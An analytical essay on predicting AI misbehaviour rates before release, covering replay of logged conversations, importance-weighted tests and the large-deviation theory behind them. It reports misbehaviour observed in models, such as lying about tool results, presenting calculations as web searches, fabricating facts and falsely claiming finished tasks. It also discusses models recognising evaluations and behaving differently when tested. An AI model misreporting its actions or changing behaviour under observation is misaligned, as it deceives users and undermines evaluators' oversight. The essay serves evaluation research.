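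The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, with GPT-5 as the grader. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

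The sample leaves out business customers, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not share their data for training, so the forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT use, though a large part. Comparing the forecasts with outcomes after release also can't reveal failures that the graders miss, because both rely on the same graders.

The third step is an advantage over weighted tests, which measure only the failures an evaluator has defined. Williams and colleagues found that their search would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search. They tested this retrospectively on one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the search would catch other failures.

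### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. They registered a first set in early March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the replay more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The paper therefore calls these forecasts "outcome-blinded". OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls them pre-registered and does not mention the revision.

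Some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies, were as follows.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

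Replay gave a good forecast for lying about tools, which became three times as common, but its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

OpenAI compared replay with two simpler forecasts, one of which assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous AI system. Replay was closer than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the main registered hypothesis failed (p = 0.66). OpenAI reports that replay's median error across all its forecasts was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates imply a median error of about a factor of 1.5 both for replay and for repeating the GPT-5.2 rates.

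The score was the negative log-likelihood of the observed counts, so the difference in score between two forecasts is the difference in their KL divergences, with the observed rate as the first argument. This gives common failures most of the influence. The large gain on lying about tools and the large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. Extremism, where replay was the better forecast, has about a fortieth of the effect of calculator hacking. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about rare failures.

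Repeating the old rate is a forecast that is hard to improve on when little changes, but it can never predict a change. Replay was closer than this forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. A developer deciding whether to release an AI system presumably cares most about the categories that change.

The other comparison was with OpenAI's hard test conversations, which cover only some kinds of disallowed content. Williams and colleagues checked whether each method predicted the direction of change from one release to the next. Among changes by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard tests in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the hard tests' six misses were on extremism, where the tests produced no failures in any release and so predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right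 in 9 of 10 cases and the hard tests in 7 of 10. Most of these cases come from the earlier releases, for which the forecasts were retrospective.

Williams and colleagues estimated real rates from the hard tests by fitting a line in each category that related the logarithm of the test rate to the logarithm of the real rate, using three earlier releases. Replay beat these estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). They do not treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the hard-test estimates after seeing the outcomes.

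Neither comparison used importance weights. The results support replay over raw or rescaled scores from hard tests, but OpenAI has not compared replay with a well-designed set of weighted tests.

### Input shift and environment mismatch

A replay forecast can be wrong because users send different inputs after the release, or because the AI system behaves differently in the replay than in the product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write r(5.4 on 5.2) for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers inputs from GPT-5.2's conversations. Then

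forecast / real rate = [ r(5.4 on 5.2) / r(5.4 on 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 on 5.4) / real rate ]

The first ratio compares the same AI system in the same environment on old and new inputs, so it measures input shift. The second compares replay with real use on inputs from the same period, so it measures environment mismatch. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Input shift can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, leaving a factor of at least 8 for the environment. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect a mismatch between the software they used to generate replies and the software in the product, and they say they have since fixed the mismatch.

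This is good evidence that a change in behaviour can distort an estimate more than a change in inputs, and exact weights would not have corrected for the change in behaviour. But the input shift was small because it was between successive versions of one product, a few months apart. Deliberately skewed tests differ much more from deployment. In the running example, leaving out the weights makes the estimate about 1,000 times too high.

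Replay also assumes that behaviour on a given input stays the same, and the 21-fold error arose because this assumption failed. The advantage of replay is that a developer can measure the resulting error by replaying an AI system that is already in use. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and found a median environment error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. To predict changes, OpenAI now compares two replays, so that errors common to both cancel. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software too much.

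The environment is hardest to reproduce when the AI system uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and a developer can't safely let an unreleased AI system repeat them on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another AI system imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then asked a third AI system to pick the real session from a pair, so an undetectable simulation would be picked 50% of the time. The third system picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the imitator could see the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

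Input shift could also grow. Failure rates often varied more from week to week within a release than between releases, although OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the AI systems during that time. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than conversations from the longer periods they used.

### When the AI system recognises a test

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily an AI system could tell tests from real use. They collected GPT-5.2's responses from real conversations, replay and a range of traditional evaluations. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each response came from an evaluation, and searched the original model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested.

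| Measure | Real traffic | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be an evaluation | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |
| Reasoning that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

On all three measures, replay was within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic. OpenAI's announcement gives 5.1% for the first.

These results are a problem for reweighting whether or not the weights depend on an input looking like a test. If they don't, a test and a real request can count as the same input even though the AI system may respond to them differently, which would break the covariate-shift assumption. If they do, the assumption may hold, but the tests hardly cover deployment. About 95% of real traffic looked real to the judge, compared with at most 1.1% of the traditional evaluations. Out of 10,000 such tests, at most 110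 would look real, and each would need a weight of at least about 86 to represent that 95% of traffic.

The dilemma matters only if an AI system behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in March 2026, report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. However, GPT-5.2 mostly recognised evaluations by their format, such as exam-style questions, and an AI system can recognise an exam question without answering it differently.

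Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to measure the effect directly. They took 371 role-playing scenarios that tempt an AI system to deceive, had an AI system rewrite each one to look more like a real request, and gave both versions to six AI systems. On average, deceptive answers fell by 25 percentage points with the rewritten scenarios, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 points.

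The AI systems therefore behaved better when the prompt looked real, which is the opposite of the usual worry. An evaluator can't assume that recognisable tests make an AI system look safer than it is. But I wouldn't read much into the size of the effect, because the rewriting could also change the task. In one example, the original prompt has the AI system play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, while in the rewritten version a user asks for advice on spreading them. An AI system might well refuse the second request for reasons unrelated to recognising a test.

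Replay may be getting easier for AI systems to recognise. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of AI systems. Replay flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol, a 53% reduction. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either system showed awareness, so stated awareness does not seem to explain Astra's better result. Unstated awareness could still explain it, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does.

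Awareness was much more common in purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it in 41.1% and 50.6% of Astra's responses at two high settings of reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period. Reweighting the results to match deployment would not have made them substantial evidence.

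### Public conversations as a stand-in

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Its creators collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues did not reweight the conversations, so the experiment shows how well an uncorrected substitute for P can work.

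For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat error is small for inputs that are two or three years old. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two AI systems would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but not good enough to settle a close decision.

The results were worse for agentic behaviour, where the AI system uses tools or carries out longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, single out six such categories, including calculator hacking and false claims to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. About 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages and 3% were just a greeting, so the sample contained few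 situations in which an agent could go wrong.

Sheahan and Carroll both helped write the paper, but their figures differ from it. For misaligned behaviour, they give an average error of 3.6-fold when the grader can see the AI system's reasoning and 4.0-fold when it cannot, compared with 2.5-fold and 3.1-fold in the paper. They explain that they added two AI systems, GPT-5 and the older o3, to the paper's three. They also use 19 categories instead of the paper's 20, adding biological risk and leaving out two others, one of which is stated awareness of being evaluated.

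The 37-fold figure must be on a different scale from the averages. Six of Sheahan and Carroll's eight misalignment categories are agentic, so if the errors in those six were 37 times larger on the same scale, the average could not be as low as 3.6. They call the 37-fold figure a comparison of "raw" errors, which a few categories with almost no failures in one dataset could easily dominate. It is safer to conclude only that WildChat is clearly worse for agentic failures, which they also found with a likelihood-based comparison.

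Weights could in principle correct some of this. If OpenAI published the average length of current conversations and the shares of the main topics, an outside evaluator could reweight WildChat to match them. No published study appears to have reweighted WildChat, or a similar dataset, to match current traffic and then checked the result against real failure rates. The nearest work is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). For each category of harmful request, it multiplies the share that an AI system does not refuse by how common the category is in real use. The running example uses the same calculation, which assumes that benchmark requests in a category are as hard to refuse as real ones.

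Newer public data would help, but an expanded version of WildChat that runs to July 2025 has huge spikes in activity towards the end. Much of that activity does not look like ordinary conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, uses only the conversations from before September 2024 for this reason. Reweighting also can't add long agentic sessions that the dataset does not contain.

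### Failures too rare for replay

Defenders of weighted tests can argue that replay works only for fairly common failures. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing it.

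For these failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias. This is importance sampling applied to real conversations. The company would sort its logs with a classifier, replay a larger share of the suspicious conversations, and weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. The company sets those chances, so it knows the weights exactly. As long as every conversation had some chance of selection, the classifier's mistakes would add noise to the estimate but not bias it.

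Skewed replay would keep the realistic inputs of plain replay and need far fewer runs, but it would still need very large logs. To find the 2,000 hazardous requests in the running example, the company would have to search about 20 million conversations. An outside evaluator with 100,000 WildChat conversations would find about ten hazardous requests if they were equally common there.

It would also have replay's other errors. The weights would be exact for past traffic, but future users may behave differently, and the replay environment may still not match the product. Williams and colleagues add that a new AI system may have abilities that old conversations do not bring out. For example, if it is the first system that can make purchases, the logs will contain few requests that could lead it to make a bad purchase, however the company samples them.

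## Whether the large-deviation theorems cover importance weights

Skewed tests and skewed replay both give the evaluator a list of results with a weight for each. Broniatowski and Cao prove a theorem on randomly weighted samples in *Weighted sampling, Maximum Likelihood and minimum divergence estimators*, but it does not apply to importance weights. Defenders of the minimum-KL fit argue that it does, which would make the weighted fit a maximum-likelihood estimate. A different large-deviation theorem does apply to importance weights, but it supports the weighted count, not the weighted fit. The best argument for the weighted fit comes from older work on maximum likelihood with a wrong model.

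### Random weights and importance weights

Broniatowski and Cao's random weights are independent of the observations they multiply, whereas an importance weight is a function of the input. In the running example, every hazardous request has a weight of 0.0005 and every chat has a weight of 2.475. These weights average 1 over the tests, as the theorem requires. Their dependence on the input is a serious problem, unlike the minor discrepancy in their variance, which is 1.45 instead of the required 1.

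If the weights are independent of the observations, the average weight on any kind of observation tends to 1 as the sample grows, so the weighted sample converges to the distribution that produced the data, here the test distribution Q. With importance weights, the average weight on hazardous requests stays at 0.0005 however many tests the evaluator runs, and the weighted sample converges to the deployment distribution P instead, which is the purpose of importance weighting.

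An estimate of 2 in 100,000 is possible only because the importance weights depend on the inputs. If the evaluator shuffled the 10,000 weights at random among the tests, they would be nearly independent of the inputs, much as the theorem requires. The 204 failures would then have an average weight of about 1, and the weighted failure rate would be about 2.04%, give or take 0.17 percentage points.

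The main estimator in Broniatowski's later paper leaves out the random weights, treating them as noise. An evaluator who left out importance weights too would report a failure rate of 2.04%. Outside exponential families, the criterion Σ W_i log p_θ(x_i) is also specific to Poisson weights, which are whole numbers, as importance weights seldom are.

The error bars do not apply to importance weights either. Random weighting leaves the usual large-sample variance unchanged, so a defender would calculate the standard error as if the 10,000 tests were deployment inputs. That gives √(0.00002/10,000), or 4.5 in 100,000, when the correct figure is 0.5 in 100,000. The same mistake can also make the error bars too narrow. If one chat had failed, this method would have given 16 in 100,000 instead of the correct 25.

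The evaluator in the example estimates one weight for each kind of input, so a single error multiplies the results of all 4,000 tool-using tasks. The theorem requires 4,000 separate errors that average out, so it doesn't cover this case even if the estimated weights are partly random.

### Sanov's theorem for importance-weighted tests

Hult and Nyquist (2012), in *Large Deviations for Weighted Empirical Measures Arising in Importance Sampling*, extend Sanov's theorem to samples weighted by a known function of the observation. They start from the fact that once the evaluator has drawn the tests, the weights are fixed, so weighting adds no further randomness.

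Consider only the failures, and let the weighted measure put w(x_i)/n on each failed test. For this measure to look like some other measure ν, the unweighted tests must look like a distribution G for which w(x)G(x) = ν(x) at every failure x. The tests are independent draws from Q, so by Sanov's theorem this has probability about exp(−n D(G‖Q)). Several distributions G may give the same ν, and the most probable of them determines the exponent:

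I(ν) = the smallest D(G‖Q) for any G with w(x)G(x) = ν(x) at every failure x

The rate function I measures divergence from the test distribution Q, since Q produced the data. The deployment distribution P enters only through w.

Apart from a mild technical condition, the theorem requires the average of exp(α w(x) 1_F(x)) under Q to be finite for every positive α. This always holds if the weights are bounded, as they are with a defensive mixture, and the result then follows from Sanov's theorem by a standard argument. Hult and Nyquist's work mostly deals with unbounded weights. Their condition can fail even when the weights grow only linearly with input length. In the example from Xu and colleagues, the length x of an input has density exp(−x) in the tests and the weight is x. If a fixed share of inputs fails at every length, the average is infinite for every α of 1 or more.

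The theorem can be used to work out how many tests are enough. Suppose that the evaluator wants less than a 1% chance of an estimate that is half the true failure rate or lower. If every failure has the same weight, this happens only when the tests fail at half their expected rate or less. Write s for the true failure rate in the tests. The closest G to Q with half that rate has divergence

(s/2) log(1/2) + (1 − s/2) log( (1 − s/2)/(1 − s) )

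For s = 2%, this is 0.00312 nats. The probability is at most exp(−0.00312 n), which falls to 1% when n = log(100)/0.00312, or about 1,500 tests. Without weighting, the evaluator would draw inputs from deployment, where s is 2 in 100,000. The divergence would then be about 3.07 × 10⁻⁶ nats, and the same guarantee would take about 1.5 million tests. With either design, the evaluator needs enough tests to produce about 30 failures on average.

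This rule is cautious because the exponential leaves out factors that change more slowly. Direct calculation puts the chance of such an underestimate with 1,500 tests at about 0.2%.

The tests in the running example also fail about 2% of the time, but the weights on their failures differ greatly. If we treat the observed failure rates as the true rates, the exponents compare as follows.

| Design | Exponent per test | Tests needed |
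|---|---|---|
| 2% of tests fail, equal weights on failures | 0.00312 | 1,500 |
| The running example | 0.000346 | 13,300 |
| Plain draws from deployment | 0.00000307 | 1.5 million |

In the running example, the minimising G describes the most likely way for the estimate to be at or below half the truth. The tests would have about 6% of the expected number of tool-use failures and 94% of the expected number of hazardous ones. With the evaluator's 10,000 tests, the theorem's exponent gives a 3% chance of such an estimate, and a direct calculation gives about 1%.

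Hult and Nyquist also propose a stricter standard, which requires the weighted sample to be accurate for every part of the failures above a chosen size. The part with the largest weights is the most likely to fall short. In the running example, tool-use failures make up half the failure rate in deployment but only 0.04% of the tests. To have less than a 1% chance of underestimating their rate by half, the evaluator would need about 75,000 tests. With the zero-variance proposal, which draws only failures, in their deployment proportions, it would take about 35 tests, however rare the failures were.

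For smaller errors, the ordinary standard error is a good guide. *Moderate Deviations for Importance Sampling Estimators of Risk Measures* (Nyquist, 2013) studies errors that shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than the standard error, under a similar condition on the weights. For an error of size c in the failure rate, the paper's rate function reduces to c²/(2V), where V is the variance of w(x) 1_F(x) under Q. This is the exponent of a normal distribution with the usual standard error.

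These results give a sound large-deviation argument for the weighted count when the evaluator knows w. They describe how the count varies around the true failure rate without requiring a fitted model. Anyone defending the weighted fit would still have to show that Sanov's theorem leads to maximising Σ w_i log p_θ(x_i).

### The likelihood when the weights are known

We can repeat the thought experiment behind maximum likelihood for importance-weighted tests. Suppose P_θ is the true deployment distribution. How likely would the evaluator be to get the observed test results?

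An observation with weight w(x) is 1/w(x) times as common in the tests as in deployment. If deployment followed P_θ, the tests would therefore follow

Q_θ(x) = ( p_θ(x)/w(x) ) / Σ_y ( p_θ(y)/w(y) )

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. By the counting argument for independent draws, the probability of reproducing the test results is about exp(−n D(P_n‖Q_θ)), where P_n is the unweighted empirical measure of the tests. Minimising this divergence means maximising

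Σ log p_θ(x_i) − n log Σ_y ( p_θ(y)/w(y) )

Each test's log-likelihood is unweighted. The weights appear only in the second term, which corrects for how the evaluator selected the tests.

Statisticians call this a biased-sampling likelihood. Vardi (1985), in *Empirical Distributions in Selection Bias Models*, used it to combine several samples, each taken by a different known selection rule, without restricting the underlying distribution. With a single sample and no restriction on P_θ, the best fit makes Q_θ equal to P_n. The fitted P_θ then gives each test a probability of w_i / Σ w_i, and its failure rate is the self-normalised weighted count, which is therefore a maximum-likelihood estimate. Gill and Wellner, in *Large Sample Theory of Empirical Distributions in Biased Sampling Models*, prove that Vardi's estimator is efficient in large samples, and point out that it can describe only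 the part of the distribution that the samples could have reached.

Vardi's condition for combining samples matters to evaluators who run separate test suites. Suppose one suite contains only chat, another only tool-using tasks and a third only hazardous requests, and the evaluator does not know how common each kind is in deployment. No suite contains anything that another could have selected, so the results don't show the relative sizes of the three groups, and Vardi's estimate has no unique value. Running the AI system on a random sample of deployment inputs would connect the suites, provided the sample included at least one input of each kind. If only one input in 10,000 were a hazardous request, the sample would have to be large.

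The biased-sampling fit and the weighted fit differ once the family restricts P_θ. In an exponential family with features f, they solve

Biased-sampling fit: average of f under Q_θ = (1/n) Σ f(x_i)

Weighted fit: average of f under P_θ = Σ w_i f(x_i) / Σ w_i

The biased-sampling fit adjusts the model's predictions to match the raw tests, while the weighted fit adjusts the tests to match deployment. As the number of tests grows, both fits approach the true distribution if the family contains it, but otherwise they can end up very different from each other.

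Many evaluators would only model how likely the AI system is to fail on a given input, and take the distribution of inputs as known. The family then has the form p_θ(x) = P(input) · p_θ(outcome given input). Dividing by the weight turns P(input) into Q(input), and the denominator equals 1 for every θ. The log-likelihood is then just

Σ log p_θ(outcome_i given input_i)

plus a constant. The weights have dropped out, so the likelihood argument leads to an unweighted fit. (They would not drop out if the evaluator had selected cases by outcome, for example by combining reported failures with a sample of ordinary conversations. Gill and Wellner apply the theory to medical studies of this sort, which compare patients who have a disease with people who do not.)

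In the running example, the unweighted fit gives a terrible answer for the family in which every input has the same failure probability θ, because it is just the raw test rate. The probability of reproducing the results for all three kinds of input is about exp(−314) at the unweighted fit, θ = 2.04%, and exp(−1,526) at the weighted fit, θ = 2 in 100,000. Both are so small that the evaluator should conclude that the family is wrong, but the weighted fit is much worse at reproducing the tests.

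This is strong evidence against the defenders' view that the weighted fit is the member of the family most likely to have produced the data. The weighted fit gives a much better estimate of the failure rate here because it is not designed to reproduce the tests.

### Weighted likelihood with a wrong model

A better justification for the weighted fit accepts from the start that the family may be wrong. Halbert White analysed ordinary maximum likelihood in this situation in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). As the data accumulate, the estimate converges to the member of the family closest in KL divergence to the distribution that produced them. Shimodaira's paper *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* proposed the weighted version, which moves the target from Q to P. The weighted average of the log-likelihood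 tends to

E_Q( w(x) log p_θ(x) ) = E_P( log p_θ(x) ) = E_P( log P(x) ) − D(P‖P_θ)

and the first term on the right does not depend on θ. The weighted fit therefore converges to the member of the family closest to deployment, whether or not the family contains the truth. This argument uses the law of large numbers and does not need large-deviation theory.

Suppose the evaluator assumes that chat never fails and that hazardous requests fail ten times as often as tool-using tasks, when the observed ratio is 100. The unweighted fit puts the failure rates at 0.86% for tool-using tasks and 8.6% for hazardous requests, which implies 9.5 failures per 100,000 deployment inputs. The weighted fit gives 0.18% and 1.8%, which implies 2.0 per 100,000. Both of the weighted fit's rates are wrong, but the errors cancel in the deployment mix.

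Weighting reduces precision when the family is right. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) explains why weights are unnecessary in that case. For each input, the average log-likelihood of the outcome is highest at the true parameter, so the true parameter is also best for any mix of inputs. Suppose the system really did fail 2% of the time on every kind of input. An unweighted fit of the single-probability family would have a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for the weighted fit. The weighted fit is less precise because weighting reduces the effective sample size by about 59%, from 10,000 to 4,082.

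*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* proves a much more general result for predicting outcomes from inputs. If the family is right, then under some regularity conditions no method has a better worst-case error than unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The error is proportional to

Tr( J_P J_Q⁻¹ ) / n

where J_P and J_Q are the Fisher information matrices for the deployment and test inputs, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In words, J_Q⁻¹ measures how uncertain the parameters are after the tests, and J_P measures how much errors in them matter in deployment. Unlike the paper's guarantee for weighted fits, this result does not require an upper limit on the weights.

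Whether or not the family is right, the large-sample variance of the weighted fit is

H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ / n

where H is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood in deployment, and G is an average over the tests that includes the square of each weight. A few large weights can therefore make the fit very unstable. For the single-probability family in the running example, this formula gives the same standard error of 0.5 in 100,000 as the weighted count. The paper also shows that weighted likelihood is close to the best possible method in at least one setting where the family is wrong, but this is a much weaker result than the one for correct families, because it covers only a specially constructed case.

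The paper suggests that modern models are so flexible that their families are nearly right, which would favour the unweighted fit. This may well be true for ordinary prediction. I find it less convincing for rare failures, because the error on ordinary chat would have to be less than about 2 in 100,000.

Even the weighted fit's guarantee concerns KL divergence, not the failure rate an evaluator wants. The model closest to deployment in KL divergence can have an inaccurate failure rate, because rare outcomes contribute little to the divergence. If the true rate is 2 in 100,000 and the model's rate is half that, the error adds only about 4 millionths of a nat. Suppose 10% of replies in deployment contain minor mistakes, and every model in the family has one serious failure per 1,000 minor mistakes. The weighted fit would match the rate of minor mistakes almost exactly, because they are far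 more common, and would put the serious failure rate at 10 in 100,000, five times the true rate. More tests would not correct this. A separate parameter for the overall failure rate would, but the estimate would then just reproduce the weighted count.

These theorems take w as given. Vardi discusses weight functions that are not completely specified, but only as an extension. If the evaluator uses fixed estimated weights ŵ, Hult and Nyquist's argument still applies to the resulting count. However, the count then converges to the average of ŵ(x) 1_F(x) under Q, which need not equal the failure rate. The chance that the count lands far from that average falls exponentially with the number of tests, whether or not the weights are right.

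## How errors in the weights change a rare failure rate

Suppose the evaluator fixes the estimated weights ŵ using data separate from the tests. On average over repeated test runs, the plain weighted estimator then gives

E_Q( ŵ(x) 1_F(x) ) = Σ_(x in F) Q(x) ŵ(x) = Σ_(x in F) P(x) · ŵ(x)/w(x)

because Q(x) = P(x)/w(x). Dividing by μ turns P into P(·|F), the distribution of failures as they occur in deployment:

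E(μ̂)/μ = the average of ŵ(x)/w(x) under P(·|F)

The relative error in the failure rate is therefore the average relative error of the weights on failures. Like the unbiasedness proof, this assumes that Q covers the failures and that behaviour on a given input stays the same. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) prove the equivalent result for using records of an old rule for choosing adverts to predict how well a new one would do.

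In the running example, tool-using tasks and hazardous requests each account for half of the failures in deployment. If the weight on hazardous requests is ten times its correct value and the weight on tool-using tasks is right, the estimate is too high by a factor of (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. If one weight is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the errors cancel. If chat never fails, an error in its weight doesn't affect the estimate.

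If every weight on a failure is within a factor of e^δ of its true value, the expected estimate is also within a factor of e^δ of the true failure rate. This holds no matter how rare failures are.

Most guarantees for estimated weights are of a different kind, such as those Xu and colleagues prove for the average squared error of the weights. Setting the hazardous weight ten times too high, at 0.005 instead of 0.0005, adds only 4 millionths to the average squared error over the tests. A 1% error in the chat weight adds about 60 times as much but doesn't change the plain estimate.

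### What normalising changes

The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the estimated weights. With many tests, it tends to a value whose ratio to μ is

(average of ŵ/w under P(·|F)) / (average of ŵ/w under P)

If all the weights are wrong by the same factor, that factor cancels in the self-normalised estimate. However, errors in the weights of inputs that never fail now affect the estimate, especially errors on chat, which makes up 99% of deployment. If the chat weight is half what it should be, the estimate is nearly twice the true rate.

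The guarantee also becomes weaker. If every weight is within a factor of e^δ of the truth, the estimate is only certain to be within a factor of e^(2δ), because the failures' weights could be too high by a factor of e^δ while all the other weights are too low by the same factor.

### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

The estimated weights ŵ imply a deployment distribution P̂(x) = ŵ(x)Q(x), scaled to sum to 1. Evaluators often judge the weights by how close P̂ is to P in KL divergence, and KLIEP chooses them by minimising D(P‖P̂).

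Suppose hazardous requests make up 0.1% of deployment, not the assumed 0.01%, and chat is correspondingly less common. The true failure rate is then 11 in 100,000, or 5.5 times the estimate. But D(P‖P̂) is only 0.0014 nats, less than 0.2% of the 0.85-nat divergence between this deployment mix and the tests. D(P‖P̂) is small because it averages the log-ratio over all of deployment, and the log-ratio is large for only one input in 1,000.

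To see how bad this can get, let p = P̂(F) be the failure rate that the evaluator calculates and q = P(F) the true one. Sorting observations into just two outcomes, failure and non-failure, cannot increase the KL divergence, so

D(P‖P̂) ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

The two sides are equal when P/P̂ takes one value on all failures and another on everything else. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) shows that the worst distribution within a given divergence has this form. We can therefore find the highest failure rate compatible with a divergence of 0.01 nats by setting the right-hand side to 0.01 and solving for q. When p and q are both small, the right-hand side is approximately q( log(q/p) − 1 ).

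For a calculated failure rate p of one in a million, the solution is q = 0.157%, since 0.00157 × (7.36 − 1) is about 0.01. The true failure rate could therefore be nearly 1,600 times the calculated one. For p equal to one in a billion, the true rate could still be 0.079%, so making the calculated rate 1,000 times smaller only halves the worst case.

Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence gives an even weaker guarantee. If the evaluator knows only that D(P̂‖P) is at most 0.01, the true failure rate could be about 1% however small the estimated rate p is.

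D(P‖P̂) must be below about 0.39p to guarantee that the true rate is at most twice the calculated one. For a rate of one in a million, that is 0.39 millionths of a nat. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, note that relative error is usually what matters for rare events. KL divergence limits the absolute error, and an absolute error of 0.157 percentage points is small but still far larger than a rate of one in a million.

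### Rényi divergence and the maximum ratio

Atar and colleagues use a family of divergences that give more influence to large ratios. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

R_α(P‖P̂) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_P̂( (P/P̂)^α )

(They divide by a further factor of α.) As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. The true failure rate is the average of (P/P̂) · 1_F under P̂, and Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product:

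P(F) ≤ [ E_P̂( (P/P̂)^α ) ]^(1/α) · P̂(F)^(1 − 1/α)

Dividing both sides by P̂(F) and substituting the definition of R_α gives the relative error:

P(F)/P̂(F) ≤ exp( ((α − 1)/α) R_α(P‖P̂) ) · P̂(F)^(−1/α)

The last factor makes the bound loose for rare failures. It is 1,000 for α = 2 and a calculated rate of one in a million, and it grows without limit as that rate falls toward zero. It approaches 1 only as α goes to infinity, when the bound becomes the largest value of P/P̂ on any observation.

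The next table gives the highest failure rate, per million, when the calculated rate is one in a million and the divergence of each order is 0.01. The exact worst case comes from the same two-outcome argument, with Rényi divergence in place of KL.

| Order α | Hölder's bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL divergence) | no useful bound | 1,570 |
| 2 | 1,005 | 101 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
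| Infinity (maximum ratio) | 1.01 | 1.01 |

A divergence of 0.01 is a stricter condition further down the table, because Rényi divergence never decreases as α increases. In the bottom row, it means that P̂ understates no input's probability by more than about 1%.

For rare events, the maximum ratio can give the tightest bound. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) calls this bound much cruder than choosing the best α for each event, which is true for fairly common events. If the hazardous share is really 0.1% instead of the assumed 0.01%, the maximum ratio is 10 and no finite α gives a tighter bound. The calculated failure rate, 0.002%, is smaller than the assumed hazardous share, so the bound has to allow for every failure being on a hazardous request, in which case the true rate would be ten times the calculated one.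 The actual factor is 5.5 because half of the calculated failures are on tool-using tasks.

### How much traffic it takes to learn a rare share

In the running example, the evaluator has to know how common hazardous requests are. If their share of deployment is s and the evaluator has m logged messages, the standard error of the estimated share, relative to s, is

√( (1 − s)/(ms) ) ≈ 1/√(ms)

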